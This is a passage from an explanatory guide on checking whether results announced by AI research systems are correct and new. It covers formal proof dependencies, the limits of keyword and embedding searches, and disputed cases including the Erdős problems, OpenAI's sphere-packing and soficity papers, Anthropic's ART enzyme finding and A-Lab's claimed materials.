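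If there is no formal proof, the evidence is the judgment of people who have read the argument, and it matters which parts they read. First Proof and the October withdrawals both show that a builder's own confidence is not enough. A statement from a named expert who has checked the central step is much better evidence than a general endorsement.

The reader should then list the results the proof depends on and check each one in the same way. Suppose a theorem relies on two earlier manuscripts, and none of the three proofs has been formalized. If each proof independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all three are sound is 0.95³, or about 86%. A formal proof removes this risk only if it includes the earlier results. Lean will also accept a theorem of the form "if A is true, then B is true", in which A is an unproved result from another paper. Because A is part of the theorem's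 statement, it will not appear in the list of axioms, so the reader has to check the statement for it.

A reader who only needs to know that the result is true can rely on the formal theorem without checking the printed proof. A mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma or a method from the paper should either find the matching theorem in the code and use that version, or check the printed argument.

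## How to check that an announced result is new

Novelty has to be checked separately from correctness. A proof assistant will accept a theorem that somebody proved in 1950, and rerunning a program will confirm a number that is already in a textbook. Nobody can rely on a theorem whose proof is wrong, but a correctly proved theorem is just as useful if it turns out to be old. In that case, the announcement gives a false impression of who found the theorem and what the AI research system can do.

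### Why automated searches miss old work

An idea can have several names. Statisticians use a method called ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* of a model to minimise

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖²,

where *y* is the data to predict, *X* is the input data, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Researchers who reconstruct images from noisy measurements call the same method Tikhonov regularisation. Neural network researchers know it as weight decay, at least when they train with ordinary gradient descent. Suppose an AI research system arrives at this formula while calibrating battery sensors and names it "magnitude-damped calibration".

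A keyword search finds papers that contain the query's words. The system takes those words from the application and its own name for the idea, so it finds papers about batteries, none of which mention ridge regression. Running ten rounds of queries instead of one helps only if the model happens to try one of the idea's older names.

Other systems compare abstracts by similarity. A program turns each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and computes

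similarity = *a* · *b* ÷ (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

which is 1 if the lists *a* and *b* point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. This copes with synonyms such as "damping" and "shrinkage". But most of an abstract is about the problem and the application, so the battery paper will probably be closer to other battery papers than to a 1970 article on regression. A lower threshold would catch more old work, but it would also flag many papers that share only a topic. An abstract also leaves out most of a paper's intermediate steps, so this method can't find an argument in the middle of someone else's proof.

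A language model asked for its own judgement might identify the formula under any name, because ridge regression appears many times in its training data. It is less likely to identify an obscure result, which a search also tends to miss. It can also fail on well-known methods: The AI Scientist classed micro-batching as new. A model given only the abstracts that a search returned can't correct for the papers the search missed, and no automated method can find unpublished work.

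### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists the problems Paul Erdős posed and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the list. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash that followed. Within days, Bloom pointed out that other people had already published the solutions GPT-5 found. On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*.

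The mistake was to infer that a problem was unsolved because the list recorded no solution, so checking the proofs would not have exposed it. One person cannot know every paper on hundreds of problems, so some entries are bound to be out of date. A model that searches for solutions to every problem marked open will succeed most easily on those entries. The ten successes were therefore a reason to doubt the list before crediting the model with ten discoveries.

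Futurism's *Do the Math* concluded that ChatGPT had merely copied "someone else's homework". That is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it undervalues the work, because finding a forgotten solution can save a mathematician months, particularly when the paper that contains it uses different terms. Weil would have had little to retract if he had announced the results as ten successful literature searches.

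In May 2026 another OpenAI model did solve an open Erdős problem. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that *n* points in a plane cannot have many more pairs exactly one unit apart than a square grid has. The model constructed sets of points with substantially more such pairs, and nine mathematicians, including Bloom, verified the result. The disproof was new but contained some known ideas. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood noted that the literature contained very similar ideas that had gone uncredited. She added that a person who knew of those results and did not credit them would be guilty of professional malpractice.

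### The decade without progress

The same problem soon led to a public dispute. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced its ten mathematical results, including the refutation of Connes's conjecture, and originally said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists who read the nearly 250-page paper disputed this description for two of the results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

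One of the two is about how densely balls of equal size can fill a space with a thousand or more dimensions. OpenAI's model lowered the best known upper limit on the density. Its proof depends on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller, of Yeshiva University, and a collaborator, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as OpenAI's own. Miller accused the company of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

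The other concerns sofic groups, which simpler groups can approximate faithfully in a particular sense. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and the model proved that at least one is not. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and colleagues found that the key step combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

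Miller objected to how an argument was credited. Fournier-Facio objected to how the history of the problem was described, because the two earlier papers showed that work on it had not stalled. They did not argue that the theorems were false or had been proved before. Most readers would take OpenAI's sentence to mean that the field had been stuck, which was misleading for soficity. OpenAI could defend the sentence by stressing the words "main result", since nobody had previously exhibited a non-sofic group.

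OpenAI reworded the announcement to make it more accurate and said it would make small updates to the paper. A spokesperson said the company was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas behind the soficity proof, and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

The missing credit is well documented, but the evidence for deliberate misconduct is weaker. A language model can reproduce an argument from its training data without recording its source, and Lean doesn't check where an argument came from. This explains how an uncredited step could reach a draft, but it doesn't excuse leaving the step uncredited in print, because the people who prepared the manuscripts with the model's help could have searched for the source of each important argument. In its announcement, OpenAI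 took responsibility for the manuscripts' correctness, which is less than an author normally takes responsibility for.

### The repeating pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a first biological discovery by its model Claude. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the find as autonomous, with "only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

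According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), AI agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe one of the top candidates, which occurs in jumbo phages (unusually large viruses that infect bacteria). It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and a long row of repeated DNA units of about 200 letters each. The researchers named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

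The row of repeats in ART resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the repeats separate short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target. Nobody has shown that the repeats in ART do anything similar. Human scientists found that, in bacteria infected with one of the viruses, the row produced distinct short RNA molecules, which suggests that it has some function. They have not shown that ART's enzyme is active, and they don't know what the system does for the virus.

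#### Why biologists called it routine

Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, so the claim of novelty rests on the repeats and the partner gene. In a widely shared post, the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does (*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, 2026, a summary of an MIT Technology Review article).

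Biologists had made this kind of discovery before. According to the McGovern Institute at MIT, Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, and his colleagues started a search from the part of a CRISPR protein that holds its guide RNA. They found another family of proteins that sit beside rows of repeats, and many of these proteins also occur in viruses that infect bacteria. Zhang's team then showed how the proteins find and cut DNA, a step still missing for ART.

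Zhang read Anthropic's manuscript and called the work "genuinely intriguing". Recul reports that Ilya Finkelstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, thinks such systems excel at "grunt work" if specialists direct them, and that he pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Narrowing 200,000 candidates to 20 is useful, and notable for a general-purpose model. But "routine" is a judgement about importance, and a pattern that is easy to find may still be one that nobody has described.

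#### Mestre's claim and Anthropic's reply

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the pattern was new. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) relays his comments to the New York Times. Mestre first found the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago", he said. His team had not published its findings, but it had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. He feared that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

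In a later interview with CNN, quoted by Recul, Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". Mestre admitted having no proof that the company had deliberately taken the work, and did not accuse it of doing so. Mestre thought it more plausible that the search had involved more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no previously published work describing the ART system. It also said that Claude had not been trained on user transcripts and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them.

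The case remains disputed and raises two questions that need different evidence. An independent biologist could check whether Mestre's team had the pattern first by comparing the dates and contents of its drafts with Anthropic's paper. Anthropic's denial does not affect this question, because unpublished work can also come first. Checking whether Claude learned of the pattern from Mestre's conversations requires Anthropic's training records. Yoon and colleagues report that the agents' transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats directly in the DNA sequence. This supports an independent discovery, though a transcript can't show everything that led Claude to notice them.

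Both sides could be right: Mestre's team may have seen the repeats first, and Claude may have found them independently. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that "many of us know about these systems", but it is unclear from this remark whether they knew about the repeats or only about the enzymes. Anthropic's claim that it knows of no earlier publication has so far held up, but no one has established the stronger claim that Claude was the first to notice the pattern.

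### A-Lab and its 41 new materials

An earlier case from materials science shows how a claim of novelty can fail because the system misidentified what it had made. A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, 2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues announced that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Computer calculations had predicted that the target materials would be stable. Machine learning models trained on published recipes proposed how to make the materials, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products with X-rays.

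The lab identified each product automatically, in three steps.

1. A machine shone X-rays of wavelength λ at the powder. Layers of atoms a distance *d* apart produce a peak at the angle θ for which λ = 2*d* sin θ, so the pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged.
2. A neural network compared the measured pattern with patterns calculated for candidate compounds and named the likely ones.
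3. Another program adjusted the details of those candidates until the calculated curve fitted the measured one as well as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. It then estimated how much of each compound the powder contained. The target counted as made if it was more than half of the product.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each of A-Lab's products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. In some of the automatic fits, the calculated curves clearly missed the data. The most common problem, though, was disorder. In the predicted compounds, each metal has its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random. Chemists already knew many such mixed compounds, and Leeman and colleagues judged that about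 two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered versions of the predicted materials.

The two versions are hard to tell apart because they have nearly the same main peaks. The ordered version also has some weaker ones. In a simplified crystal where metals A and B alternate, with scattering strengths *f*_A and *f*_B, the ratio of an extra peak to a main peak is about

(*f*_A − *f*_B)² ÷ (*f*_A + *f*_B)².

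An atom's scattering strength is roughly its number of electrons. Magnesium has 12 and nickel has 28, so an ordered crystal's extra peaks would be about 16% as strong as the main ones, and a chemist who doesn't see them should suspect that the crystal is disordered. Manganese and iron have 25 and 26, so the extra peaks would be only 0.04% as strong, far too weak to see in a routine measurement. X-rays alone could not justify announcing an ordered compound of those two metals. If a program's candidates include the ordered structure but not the disordered one, it will match the main peaks and report the ordered structure for either pair of metals.

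Mistaking a disordered material for an ordered one can also make a known material appear new. A database may list the disordered material under a formula that shows two metals sharing a position, so a search for the ordered structure won't find it.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley team, conceded that a person could do a better refinement than the software. He defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, and the team stood by its claim that the lab had made the compounds. The defence has some force as a claim about robotics, since the lab planned and ran hundreds of experiments with little help. But it doesn't support the claim of 41 new materials, which needs evidence that each product was the ordered compound and not a known disordered one. Leeman and colleagues have the better case here, although the same data can't prove that a product was disordered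 either if X-rays can hardly distinguish the metals in it.

### How to look for earlier work

Before searching, the reader should describe the result without using the name its makers gave it, stating the inputs, what is done to them and the output. For the battery example, the description is "fit the data while penalising the squared size of the weights". For an A-Lab compound, it is the elements and the arrangement of atomic positions, without assuming which metal occupies which position. The description has to match the finished result rather than the original idea.

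#### Searching by mechanism

The reader can then search for the description as well as the name, using terms from neighbouring fields and searching the full text of papers where possible. It also helps to check papers that cite the closest known work, because one of them may have solved the problem under a different name. For a proof, it helps to search for each important step separately. A search for the argument behind OpenAI's sphere-packing theorem might have led to Miller's paper, even though a search for the theorem itself would have found nothing.

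Language models are good at finding earlier work, as GPT-5 showed with the Erdős problems. The reader can give a model a plain description of the result and ask which existing method or theorem is equivalent to it, or where someone has used the same step. Asking whether the idea is novel tends to produce a yes. The reader should open any paper the model names and find the matching passage, since models sometimes misread papers or invent references.

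#### Asking a specialist

A specialist may recognise an idea within minutes and may know about work that is still unpublished. The best person to ask is someone outside the project who has published on the closest known result. Bloom could have explained what "open" meant before Weil posted. For ART, a search for experts on bacterial reverse transcriptases could have turned up Mestre, Gao and colleagues, whose paper *UG/Abi* covers a diverse family of these enzymes. Feng Zhang, a co-author of that paper, did read Anthropic's manuscript, so consulting one leading expert does not guarantee that a result is new, especially when another laboratory may have unpublished work.

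The question matters too. "Is this interesting?" produces a different answer from "Have you seen this before, and who else might have?"

#### Weighing a search that finds nothing

Suppose an AI research system produces 100 ideas, of which 80 are old. Its literature search identifies 60% of the old ideas and never rejects a new one. The system discards 48 ideas and keeps 52, of which 32, or 62%, are old. If a specialist then catches 60% of the remaining old ideas, the share falls to 39%. These numbers are invented, but whenever a system produces mostly old ideas, a search has to be very thorough before finding no match is good evidence that an idea is new. A second search with the same keywords adds little, because it will miss the same papers.

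An honest announcement would name the databases, the queries and the date of the search, and say that the search found no earlier report. "First" and "no progress for a decade" are claims about everyone else's work, so they need support from people who know the field.

When an earlier paper turns up, the reader should check how much of the announced result it contains. If it contains the whole result, as with the ten Erdős problems, the system has done a literature search. The theorem is still new if the earlier paper contains only one step of the proof, as with sphere packing, but the announcement needs to cite that paper.
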